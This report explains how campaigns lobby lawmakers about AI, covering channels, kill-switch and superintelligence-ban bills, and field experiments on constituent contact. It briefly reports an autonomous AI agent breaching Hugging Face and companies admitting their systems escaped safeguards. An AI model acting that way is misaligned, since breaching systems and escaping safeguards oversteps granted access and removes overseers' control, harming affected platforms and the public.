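# Campaigns that contact legislators about AI: what they ask for and what is known about their influence

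## How campaigns reach lawmakers, and the steps from contact to law

Campaigns that contact legislators about artificial intelligence (AI) try to move elected representatives, or the agencies that write detailed rules, towards a particular position on the technology. Advocacy groups, AI companies, trade associations, unions and loose networks of volunteers all run them. A campaign's request, meaning what it wants a given lawmaker to do, can range from a small step, such as signing a statement or calling for a hearing, to a large one, such as supporting safety duties for developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) or a ban on superintelligence (AI that would surpass human abilities across most fields).

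### The channels

The most familiar channel is constituent contact, meaning emails, calls and visits from people who live in the area a legislator represents. Legislators care about these people because they vote, but few of the messages reach the legislator directly. In the US Congress, a junior aide called the legislative correspondent drafts the form letters sent in reply. Campaigns often write the messages they ask constituents to send, so an office may receive hundreds of near-identical emails in a week. Coordinated messages like these are called a mass comment campaign.

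In a direct briefing, an advocate or paid lobbyist meets the legislator or, more often, a member of staff, to explain the issue and make a request. This doesn't require public involvement. An open letter is public, and its influence comes from its signatories and press coverage. Nobody has a duty to answer it.

Campaigns can also use two more formal channels, public consultations and committee hearings. Governments sometimes hold a public consultation, in which anyone may send written comments on a proposal. At hearings, outsiders testify before a legislative committee. In the US Congress, witnesses testify at the committee's invitation. Each makes short oral remarks, submits a longer written statement and then takes questions from members, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research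 arm.

British select committees, the cross-party groups that scrutinise government, are easier for campaigns to reach. They usually open an inquiry by publicly inviting written evidence, then call some of the people who wrote in. The government has committed to answering each committee report within 60 days, though it often takes longer, according to the Institute for Government's *Select committees*. A campaign that gets its proposal into a committee's recommendations can therefore expect a written reply from ministers, which emails alone do not guarantee.

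### From a message to a law

Between the first email and any change in the world lie a good many steps, and a request can fail at each one.

| Step | What a campaign can count | Why it may go no further |
|---|---|---|
| An office reads a message | Emails sent, calls made | Staff send a form reply |
| A legislator or aide takes a meeting | Meetings held | A meeting commits nobody |
| The legislator endorses the request in public | Signatures, cosponsors, speeches | An endorsement binds nobody |
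| A chamber debates the issue or a committee holds a hearing | Sessions, witnesses, mentions | No bill need follow |
| A member introduces a bill or amendment | Texts introduced | Most never come to a vote |
| Legislators vote | Votes for and against | Another chamber or a veto stops it |
| The bill becomes law | Statutes | Duties may be weak or start years later |
| An agency enforces the law | Inspections, fines, changed conduct | The agency lacks staff, money or will |

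The Congressional Research Service notes that many bills skip parts of the standard sequence. A US bill can advance without a hearing, for example.

Most of the figures that campaigns publish come from the top three rows, because early steps produce numbers within weeks, while a law may take years. The British campaign to ban superintelligence, for instance, counts the parliamentarians who back its statement. Emails sent measure a campaign's effort, and meetings held measure its access. A public endorsement is the first row in which a legislator does something others can see, but it still requires little of the legislator.

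Many bills fail after they are introduced. In Britain, members of parliament (MPs) and peers (members of the House of Lords) who are not ministers can introduce private members' bills. They introduced 2,516 between 2010 and 2024. Of these, 698 had a second reading (the first debate on a bill's principle) scheduled, and 110, or about 4 per cent, became law, according to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*. American states pass a larger share. They enacted 144 of the 1,208 AI bills introduced in 2025, about 12 per cent, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

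British bills that passed second reading and secured a committee date did much better, and more than half became law. But many of the bills that get that far already have the government's support, and some are bills that ministers drafted and handed to a willing MP, so pushing a bill past second reading does not necessarily give it even odds.

A bill can achieve its aim even if it fails. In 2018 a single MP, Christopher Chope, blocked a private member's bill against "upskirting" (taking photographs under someone's clothing), and the government then introduced its own bill. The Institute for Government observes that MPs now often use private members' bills to press for a change in government policy, with little hope of passing them. Judging a campaign only by whether its bill passed would miss such cases.

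### Legislators and regulators

Legislators make law and answer to voters, but they may ignore any message they receive. Regulators can use only the powers that a law has given them, so they cannot ban superintelligence at the public's request unless a statute allows it. Unlike legislators, American regulators have a duty to consider what the public writes to them.

The procedure is called rulemaking. A member of the public can start it with a petition, and an agency that wants ideas early can publish an advance notice asking for them, according to *The Rulemaking Process* (2013), a guide from the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The agency then publishes a proposed rule and takes comments. The law sets no length for the comment period, though an executive order recommends at least 60 days, according to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard's environmental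 and energy law programme (EELP). After that, the agency must consider every relevant comment that arrived on time. If it goes ahead, it must publish its reasons and respond to all significant issues that commenters raised, according to *Rulemaking*, from ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure.

The final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposed one, in the words of the government's *Reg Map 2020* (2020), so a comment that demands something entirely different comes too late. The White House also reviews significant rules before publication.

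Sending many copies of the same message is therefore less useful to a campaign when it writes to an agency than when it writes to a legislator. A legislator's office that receives 5,000 identical emails learns that 5,000 people cared enough to click, but an agency that receives 5,000 identical comments has only one set of issues to answer. A single technical comment that raises a new and significant problem gives the agency another issue to answer. AI-related federal regulations are also more frequent than AI-related laws. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual data survey from a Stanford University institute, counts 25 AI-related national laws that the United States passed between 2016 and 2025, and 58 AI-related federal regulations in 2025 alone. Nearly half of those 58 came from the Executive Office of the President.

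### Where a well-supported request stops

Having many supporters helps a bill only if they include the legislators who control its progress. In Congress, each committee receives far more bills than it can examine, and its chair chooses which ones get a hearing or a vote. A bill with a hundred cosponsors can go two years without either because the chair has other priorities.

AI makes this worse because it falls under so many committees. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft AI law in June 2026. As one bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it up. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the full House by mid-September, according to the reporter Akul Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The rules for the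 most powerful AI systems were in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, before a different committee. A single panel for AI would be one remedy, but some of the committee leaders due to take over in January 2027 lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction, according to press reporting relayed in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

A bill that leaves committee needs floor time. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide what comes up. In the Senate, most bills need three-fifths of the members, usually 60 of 100, to end debate and reach a final vote. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which concerns who pays for the grid upgrades that large data centres need, passed the House by 417 votes to 3 in September 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) reports that Senate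 Democrats then blocked it on a 57–43 vote. The president can veto a bill that passes both chambers, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Overrides are rare, so the prospect of a veto shapes bills long before they reach him.

The British government can block bills much as a president can with a veto, because it controls most of the parliamentary timetable. Private members' bills get 13 Fridays a year. Speeches on them have no time limit, so one or two MPs can talk until the day ends. Supporters need 100 MPs present and voting to cut them off, and most MPs are in their constituencies on Fridays. The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) notes that the government itself often objects, and that a bill without its support has no realistic chance.

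Whips are MPs whose job is to make sure party colleagues vote as the leader wants. An MP who defies their strictest written instruction, the three-line whip, can lose a promotion or even membership of the parliamentary party. Labour suspended seven of its MPs from the parliamentary party in July 2024 after they voted against the government over a benefit cap, according to the Institute for Government's *Whips*. An MP may sincerely sign a campaign's statement and still vote the other way when instructed to, so even a hundred backbench signatures give a campaign less influence than they seem to if no minister supports it.

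### How to tell whether a campaign changed anything

Whether a campaign influenced lawmakers depends on what they would have done without it, which nobody can observe directly. The best substitute is a field experiment, in which researchers randomly choose which legislators a campaign will contact and then compare the two groups. Because the choice is random, the groups should be alike on average in party, opinions and everything else before the campaign begins.

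Suppose a campaign contacts 100 legislators chosen at random and leaves another 100 alone. Of the contacted legislators, 40 later back its bill, as do 30 of the others. Judging by the second group, about 30 of the 40 would have backed the bill anyway, so the best estimate of the campaign's effect is ten more supporters per 100 legislators contacted. The campaign could still truthfully announce that 40 legislators supported the bill after hearing from it.

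If support rises from 30 to 40 per cent, it has risen by ten percentage points, or by 33 per cent of its starting level. Both figures are correct, but campaigners have an obvious reason to prefer the second, which is larger. The lower the starting level, the larger the gap between the two figures for the same rise in points.

Suppose next that only 50 of the 100 offices assigned to be contacted answered the phone. Looking only at those 50 would bias the comparison, since offices that answer are probably friendlier or better staffed than those that do not. Researchers therefore usually report the intention-to-treat effect, the difference between all offices assigned to contact and all those not assigned, whether or not the contact took place. Here it is still ten points. If unanswered calls did nothing, the whole effect came from the 50 offices that answered, and the effect on them was about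 20 points.

Chance can also produce a gap. With groups of 100, a measured difference of ten points has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the result is compatible with no effect. A researcher would need roughly 360 legislators in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of this size, but the US House of Representatives has 435 members and the House of Commons has 650. Even a well-run experiment on a single chamber can therefore miss an effect that a campaign would value. Legislators also talk to each other, and if contacted members persuade uncontacted ones, the gap between the groups shrinks even though the campaign is working.

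A shift in support affects the law only if it changes the result. Ten more House votes for the Ratepayer Protection Act would not have done so, but three more in the Senate would have brought it to 60.

Campaigns rarely choose which legislators to contact at random. They have limited time, so they go first to those most likely to agree, which makes it hard to tell whether contact changed anyone's position. If the 100 contacted legislators in the example had been the 100 friendliest, the same 40 might have supported the campaign without being contacted. For a long time researchers could say little about the effect of contact. In Good Authority's *Does Constituent Contact Matter?* (2013), a reader asked two political scientists whether contacting senators affects their votes. Neither could recall a study of that narrow question, and they attributed the gap mainly to a lack of data, since only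 legislators' offices knew how much mail they received. Researchers have since run experiments with both constituent messages and briefings.

A campaign's influence is even harder to measure because opponents are usually lobbying on the same bill in the same weeks. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, testified against a broad Connecticut AI bill in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May. He signed it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The group's lobbying may still have weakened the bill. Similarly, a safety campaign whose bill fails may still have prevented something worse.

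Finally, news affects every legislator at once. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order the most powerful AI systems to slow or shut down. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A group that had spent that spring asking Congress for shutdown powers could claim the bill as its own success, and a simple before-and-after comparison would seem to support the claim. An experiment that contacted only some legislators would be less likely to mislead, because the legislators it didn't contact would have seen the same news.

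## What AI campaigns ask lawmakers to do

Campaigns usually begin by asking for something a legislator can grant in half an hour, then make larger requests. The common requests, from least to most demanding for the legislator, are to take a meeting, sign a statement, speak in public, hold a hearing, propose an amendment, sponsor a bill and vote for it.

### From a meeting to a vote

A meeting takes only staff time from an office. Alon Torres, a volunteer who briefs congressional offices on AI risk, has published the papers for these meetings as *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, which include a four-page briefing to leave behind and a one-page cheat sheet for the speaker. On the cheat sheet, Torres advises always having a next step ready, because a legislator who hears only about a huge problem is left with nothing to do.

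Adding a signature is slightly riskier for lawmakers, because opponents can quote it later. Speaking in Parliament takes more effort, but campaigns value it because ministers have to respond. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked what powers the government was considering over superintelligent AI that threatens national security. Two weeks later a minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that existing rules covered AI but that the possible development of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That December the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where a minister gives the final speech and nobody can call a vote (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 10th December 2025*, 2025).

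A hearing takes committee time that the chair could spend on another subject. An amendment needs exact wording, which colleagues can criticize. Sponsoring a bill ties a legislator's name to every clause, while cosponsoring someone else's is a smaller commitment. A vote is usually the hardest request to grant, because party whips enforce the party's position.

The ranking is rough because the content of a request matters as well as its form. President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. So a Republican lawmaker may find it easier to cosponsor a modest safety bill than to sign a statement about human extinction.

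### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, tries to move legislators toward its position one step at a time. It describes its method in *The Direct Institutional Plan* and invites anyone to copy it. Campaigners first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then inform everyone relevant in the democratic process, including civil servants and journalists, and persuade them to take a stance on those policies. The policies include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence and a licensing system for advanced AI. Companies would also have to show, before running an AI, that it won't use forbidden capabilities such as hacking.

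ControlAI's *How to Help* tells organisations to identify the officials who matter most for AI policy and contact them directly, using personal networks to reach those who publish no contact details. The organisations then make the case about AI risk and offer a policy brief written for that country.

In Britain, ControlAI's staff brief parliamentarians one to one and ask each one to publicly support binding regulation, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum. ControlAI reports that more than one in three of the lawmakers it briefed in its pilot did so. The figure excludes lawmakers who never took a meeting, who were probably less receptive.

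Some supporters then make the argument themselves. One urged the Labour government to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The last step is parliamentary action. ControlAI wrote a ban bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, and invites parliamentarians to table it. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has taken all of these steps. He signed the statement, led an amendment on which ControlAI advised, argued for action in an article that cites a coalition of over 125 parliamentarians, and introduced the ban bill in September 2026.

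Ready-made bill text saves a legislator work, but it lets opponents present the bill as someone else's. *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), published by the conservative site RedState, relayed a claim that ControlAI had drafted the American ban bill in London. The evidence was a line from TIME magazine that ControlAI "wrote the U.K. bill and consulted on the U.S. one", which supports only the claim that ControlAI was consulted on the American bill. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that wants to halt the most advanced AI development, avoids this problem. Its planned kit for officials includes a hand-signed letter, two books and a booklet of legislative ideas, but no draft legislation.

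### The British and Canadian statements

A signature on ControlAI's statement means different things in different countries. The British text in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* opens with the warning by Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads that AI could cause human extinction, then describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Its request is much milder. Signatories call on Britain to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, as CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the party to keep it.

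Signatories of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada call on the country to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime, a phrase from nuclear arms control, to prohibit the development of superintelligence. This aim is far more ambitious than that of the British version, but the statement requires no domestic law, and it would succeed only if other governments agreed. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany reuses the text, including the sentence that calls on Canada to negotiate.

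The more than 100 British parliamentarians who signed have therefore endorsed regulation, but they may not all support a ban. A better measure of support for a ban is the letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

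### What the requests look like as law

Requests for testing, audits and incident reports have produced several American bills. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would give the energy secretary 90 days to set up a federal testing programme, according to its 2025 entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. It would cover systems that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to CongressDocket. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would instead require audits and assessments that vary with a company's revenue and resources. A new official in the Commerce Department could license independent organisations to assess developers, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN.

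The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order developers to use it. Companies would also have to report incidents and preserve records, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. One trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend, according to a news report that his office reprinted.

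Sobel's amendment to a British cyber security bill, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would allow regulations giving a minister the power to shut down data centres or the AI systems running in them. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as severe, large-scale harm to human life. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order.

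Few of the leading AI developers are based in the UK, so data centres are a natural target for its lawmakers, but a UK minister can't switch off a model that runs abroad. *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, argues that a kill switch can work only with international agreement on when and how to use it.

ControlAI announced in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that the amendment "defines superintelligence" and could be the first law to do so. The word appears only in the final subsection, which lists topics for a report the minister must write every six months, so deleting the word would not change the shutdown powers.

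The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause work on AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2025 testing bill. Regulators can estimate the number of calculations before a model exists, but can measure its abilities only afterwards. According to The Standard, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold, or deploy one they hadn't yet released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. On that description, companies could keep selling existing models but could not update them, even to fix a safety fault. The length of the pause would depend partly on how fast Congress funded the department and the government filled its posts.

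The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. Individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", a legal action that forces it to dissolve, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

ControlAI's British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would set harsher penalties for individuals, up to life in prison. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and courts would have to order the models destroyed. The bill would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban and hold a ministerial meeting on the subject at least every six months.

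### How the definitions of superintelligence differ

Drafters in the two countries used different tests for superintelligence. The American wording also changed during September 2026, between the summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that Sanders and Casar released and the bill they introduced three weeks later.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| British bill | AI that can seriously damage UK security because it can defeat or evade the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police |
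| US summary, 3 September | AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| US bill as introduced, 23–24 September | AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or can act to destroy or disempower humanity |

The American test mainly compares AI with people. Regulators could run these comparisons, though they would argue about which fields to include. The change from "match" to "surpass" matters because a prosecutor could argue that products already on sale match people on a broad range of tasks.

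The British test depends on what an AI could do to the state. A specialised program able to knock out police networks might meet it, but an AI that outperformed every scientist and threatened nobody would not. The offence would be difficult to prove, because nobody can safely test whether an AI could overcome the army, and there might be no conclusive evidence until one had done so.

Drafters in both countries dealt with this by also restricting precursors, the abilities and activities that could lead to superintelligence. The British bill names four precursor skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons, all without meaningful human control. It would be a crime to deliberately work towards materially improving any of these skills. If a company's work improved one unintentionally, a court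 would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence, then decide whether the company had behaved recklessly. Developers would also have to manage abilities that spill over into a precursor skill. Coding is one example, since a model that becomes better at finding software flaws may also become better at exploiting them.

The American bill lists six precursor traits and would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, notes that the first trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors' press release credited today's models with automating research and hacking into computers. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems the leading laboratories already have, and the quoted text supports that reading.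 People who think those systems are already too dangerous will see this as the bill's purpose, but a legislator who thought the ban covered only future technology would have reason to reconsider.

### Tools for citizens

Most people who contact a legislator about AI use a form or a script and never read these bills. ControlAI offers message forms that take a minute or two to complete. Resistbot turns a text message into a letter to an elected official, and 5 Calls, an American non-profit, provides phone scripts.

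ControlAI supplied the content for 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, which has a script of about 70 words. Callers give their name, city and postcode, which identify them as constituents, and then ask the representative to cosponsor and support H.R. 9917. With the bill number, an aide can record the call without interpreting it, and the campaign can check later whether the representative became a cosponsor. Callers give one reason, that AI is developing at a speed that could exceed human understanding. Those who reach voicemail are asked to leave a full street address so that the office counts the call. The script does not mention extinction or superintelligence, although ControlAI exists to prevent both.

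The template has a space for a representative or a senator, but senators can't cosponsor a House bill. The page also describes mandatory testing before deployment, which Lieu's office doesn't list among the bill's main provisions.

Callers using 5 Calls' *Demand Federal Regulation of AI* page choose one to three of six requests, including the ban bill, the Kill Switch Act, a dedicated congressional committee and hearings on companies' admissions that their systems escaped safeguards. Callers can choose what they care about, but an office may hear different requests from people who used the same page. 5 Calls also promotes campaigns to abolish the immigration agency ICE and impeach the defence secretary, so its users probably lean left. Republican offices may hear from few of them, a drawback for a bill that needs Republican votes.

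### Requests from industry and sceptics

Many technology companies and trade groups request preemption, a national law that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. In 2025, supporters in Congress added a version to a budget bill that would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. An opponent quotes this text in the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*. The U.S. Senate removed the provision. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed Connecticut's bill, calls for one AI rulebook. Supporters usually argue that a company serving the whole country shouldn't have to follow fifty different laws.

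Others object to the restrictions themselves. On the day the Sanders–Casar bill was announced, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" because better AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families. ITIF (2026) accepts, however, that advanced AI raises real questions. The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 likewise rules out mandatory licensing of new models but includes some national security measures, according to The Standard.

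According to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), the British government also declined to back a ban but is exploring narrower action on national security risks.

Opponents of a safety bill often need only inaction from legislators, such as a committee chair never scheduling the bill. Federal preemption of state AI laws is harder for them to win because it requires a new law, which faces the same obstacles as a safety bill. Safety groups therefore benefit when Congress does not act on preemption.

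Safety campaigners also disagree with each other. ControlAI does not support moratoriums on AI data centres, such as the one proposed in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), arguing that they don't address the risk of extinction.

### Narrow requests or broad ones

Campaigners have to choose between asking for a narrow measure that could pass soon and asking for everything they want. The Kill Switch Act is the clearest example of a narrow request. It has a Democratic and a Republican sponsor, and Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. A legislator can support it without believing that AI could end humanity. The Sanders–Casar bill combines a ban, a pause, a new cabinet department and a foreign policy, so anyone who dislikes one part has a reason to oppose the whole bill. By November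 Casar was proposing a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, which he thought might attract Republican support.

Even a short bill can be hard to write. Reason notes that the Sanders–Casar bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. ControlAI's British draft offers a possible starting point. It treats AI research as automated when an AI shapes the aims or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. Under that rule, an engineer could use AI to write code but couldn't leave it to run a research programme.

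The argument for broad requests is that narrow ones may not solve the problem. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing development would do nothing about the extinction threat and that only a worldwide ban would address it. If he is right, a kill switch would be of limited use because a superintelligent system might stop anyone from using it. A modest law could also let legislators feel they had dealt with the issue. Campaigners who never mention extinction can't find out whether legislators would accept the argument that AI could cause it.

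Torres's cheat sheet records an early warning, which proved wrong, that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". This is limited evidence of support for broad requests, because the British signatories accepted an alarming description of the risk alongside a request that the governing party had already promised to meet. The Canadian statement and the letter backing Sobel's bill are better evidence, because their signatories endorsed a prohibition.

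ControlAI does both, calling openly for a ban while promoting shutdown powers in London and Washington. Its US director, Connor Leahy, welcomed the Kill Switch Act as a step in the right direction but added that "more work is needed". A campaign does not have to choose until lawmakers offer a trade. If Congress proposed modest federal safety duties in return for preemption, groups that wanted a ban would have to decide whether those duties were worth losing every state AI law.

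## Experiments with messages from constituents

Only a few researchers have randomly chosen which legislators would hear from constituents and then compared the two groups' votes. They worked in American state legislatures and none of the bills concerned AI, but their experiments are the best evidence on whether an email or phone call can change a vote.

### Emails in New Hampshire

Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, worked with Clean Air Works for New Hampshire, a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. He randomly divided 120 state legislators into a treatment group and a control group, according to *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee 2020), a review written for campaigners. The coalition's email software let supporters write only to legislators in the treatment group, and Bergan compared how the two groups voted on two pivotal motions.

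The legislators in the treatment group received about three emails each. Their support for the coalition's position was 20 percentage points higher, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, in which the blogger Michael Dickens estimates what such campaigns cost. A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so the same ratio of emails to constituents would mean about 770 emails to a member of the US House of Representatives.

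The 120 legislators in the experiment were a minority of the more than 400 in New Hampshire. If the coalition left out firm supporters and firm opponents, the 20-point gain would apply only to persuadable legislators and would overstate the effect on the rest.

Chance could also account for part of the gain. If each group had 60 members who were evenly split on the bill, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way before any statistical adjustment, which a 20-point effect barely exceeds. Small experiments that find a significant effect also tend to exaggerate it, because a true effect of five or ten points would be significant only if chance had enlarged it.

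Bergan called the effect substantial. In his conclusion, reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), he also suspected that phone calls would work better than emails. He based this on polls in which legislators said they paid more attention to calls and visits, and on research on voter turnout in which face-to-face contact worked far better than email.

### Phone calls in Michigan

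In 2011 a non-profit, the School-Community Health Alliance of Michigan, was campaigning for a bill to require every school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy. Bergan and his colleague Richard Cole built an experiment into that campaign to test phone calls, and it covered all 148 state legislators (*Call Your Legislator*, 2015).

The researchers sorted the legislators by party, chamber, how Republican their district was, whether they had sponsored the bill and how they had voted on an earlier one. They then randomly assigned the legislators in each category to groups, so that the groups would start out similar. One group was to receive 22 calls, another 33, another 65, and the control group none.

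A political consulting firm phoned constituents and read them a short script about a Michigan boy who had killed himself after older students assaulted him. The firm asked whether they would urge their legislator to vote yes. If they agreed, the firm connected them directly to the legislator's office. It spread the calls evenly over two weeks.

Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the final bill. This is an intention-to-treat effect, so it is based on assignment rather than the actual number of calls, which differed slightly from the targets. Bergan gives the range as 11 to 12 points in a later article for a London School of Economics blog. The article's introduction mistakenly says "percent", but the body says "percentage points".

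Dickens describes both the New Hampshire and Michigan results as statistically significant, but significant estimates can still be imprecise. A 12-point result that barely passed the usual test would be compatible with a true effect anywhere from almost zero to 24 points.

The number of calls made no detectable difference. The group assigned 65 calls seemed to respond slightly less than those assigned 22 or 33, though chance could explain that. If Bergan and Cole split the legislators into four equal groups, each had 37 members, and a comparison between any two had a margin of error of around 20 points. The experiment therefore could not have detected a moderate benefit from extra calls, and it is only weak evidence that they don't help.

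Bergan's explanation is that state legislators rarely hear from constituents on most issues, so even a few calls are informative. Large volumes might also make an office suspect an organised campaign. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* describes a survey of state legislators in which message volume had no effect on their responses to prominent issues and a negative effect on less prominent ones. The paper argues that an extra email now costs so little to generate that large numbers tell a legislator little, and that trust in the sender matters more. Legislators' survey answers may differ from their votes, but this argument fits the Michigan result.

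Bergan and Cole also checked whether ten characteristics, such as party, gender and the closeness of the last election, changed the effect. Only party appeared to, and that result was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because ten independent tests have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive at the usual threshold. A party difference was still plausible, since some Republicans saw the bill as a way to promote gay rights.

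The calls did not represent public opinion, because the firm connected only people who had heard the script and agreed to support the bill. A legislator might have heard from 22 supporters in a district where most people were opposed or indifferent. Bergan and Cole acknowledge that such contacts are not an unbiased sample. Their result shows that legislators respond to the constituents they hear from, which helps organised campaigns but may not improve representation.

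### District polls in New Mexico

For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals before a special legislative session in the summer of 2008. They sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinion.

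The treatment contained no request and no pressure from an advocacy group, so the most likely explanation is that legislators had misjudged what their constituents wanted. Butler and Nickerson conclude that legislators want to be more responsive and can be when they have solid information.

An AI campaign could use this method, but the poll might show a legislator that the district disagrees with the campaign. A legislator can learn little about one district from a national figure, such as the 86 per cent support for shutdown powers that Ted Lieu's office cites.

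In 2014, the political scientist Alexander Coppock tested whether legislators had passed the results on to colleagues in the other group. He concluded that they had, and that the total effect was nearly twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had estimated. He later withdrew the claim because a coding error had made his analysis treat all legislators as equally close to one another in ideology, as he explained in a correction to *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2017).

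After the correction, Coppock estimated that receiving the results lowered support for the bill by 25 points, and that having ideologically similar colleagues who received them lowered it by 15. The 95 per cent intervals were very wide, running from a fall of 62.5 points to a rise of 17.5 for the first estimate and from a fall of 32.5 to a rise of 20 for the second. He concluded that the experiment was too small to detect such spillovers. His correction does not settle whether legislators passed the information on, and it does not overturn Butler and Nickerson's finding that those who received it voted more in line with opinion in their districts.

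### Whether it matters who calls

In Michigan, an advocacy group organised the calls but constituents made them. Yan's (2020) field experiment, *Do Interest Groups or Constituents Influence Roll-Call Votes?*, compared calls from constituents with calls from an interest group's staff. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports that a call from a staff member made state legislators no more likely to support the group's legislation, while there was some evidence that calls from constituents did persuade them. The paper's own four experiments with lobbyists also found no significant effect.

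If the difference is real, an advocacy group with one hour to spend on a state legislator may do better to find a constituent who will call than to call itself. But "some evidence" is a cautious phrase, and finding an effect for one group and none for another does not establish that the two groups differ. Jeff Smith, a former Missouri state senator, reached a similar conclusion without an experiment in *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying*. He found that campaign contributions had no statistically significant effect on policy outcomes, while constituent contact seemed to have a substantial one. But people may write more often about bills that are already advancing, which would make their letters look more effective than they are.

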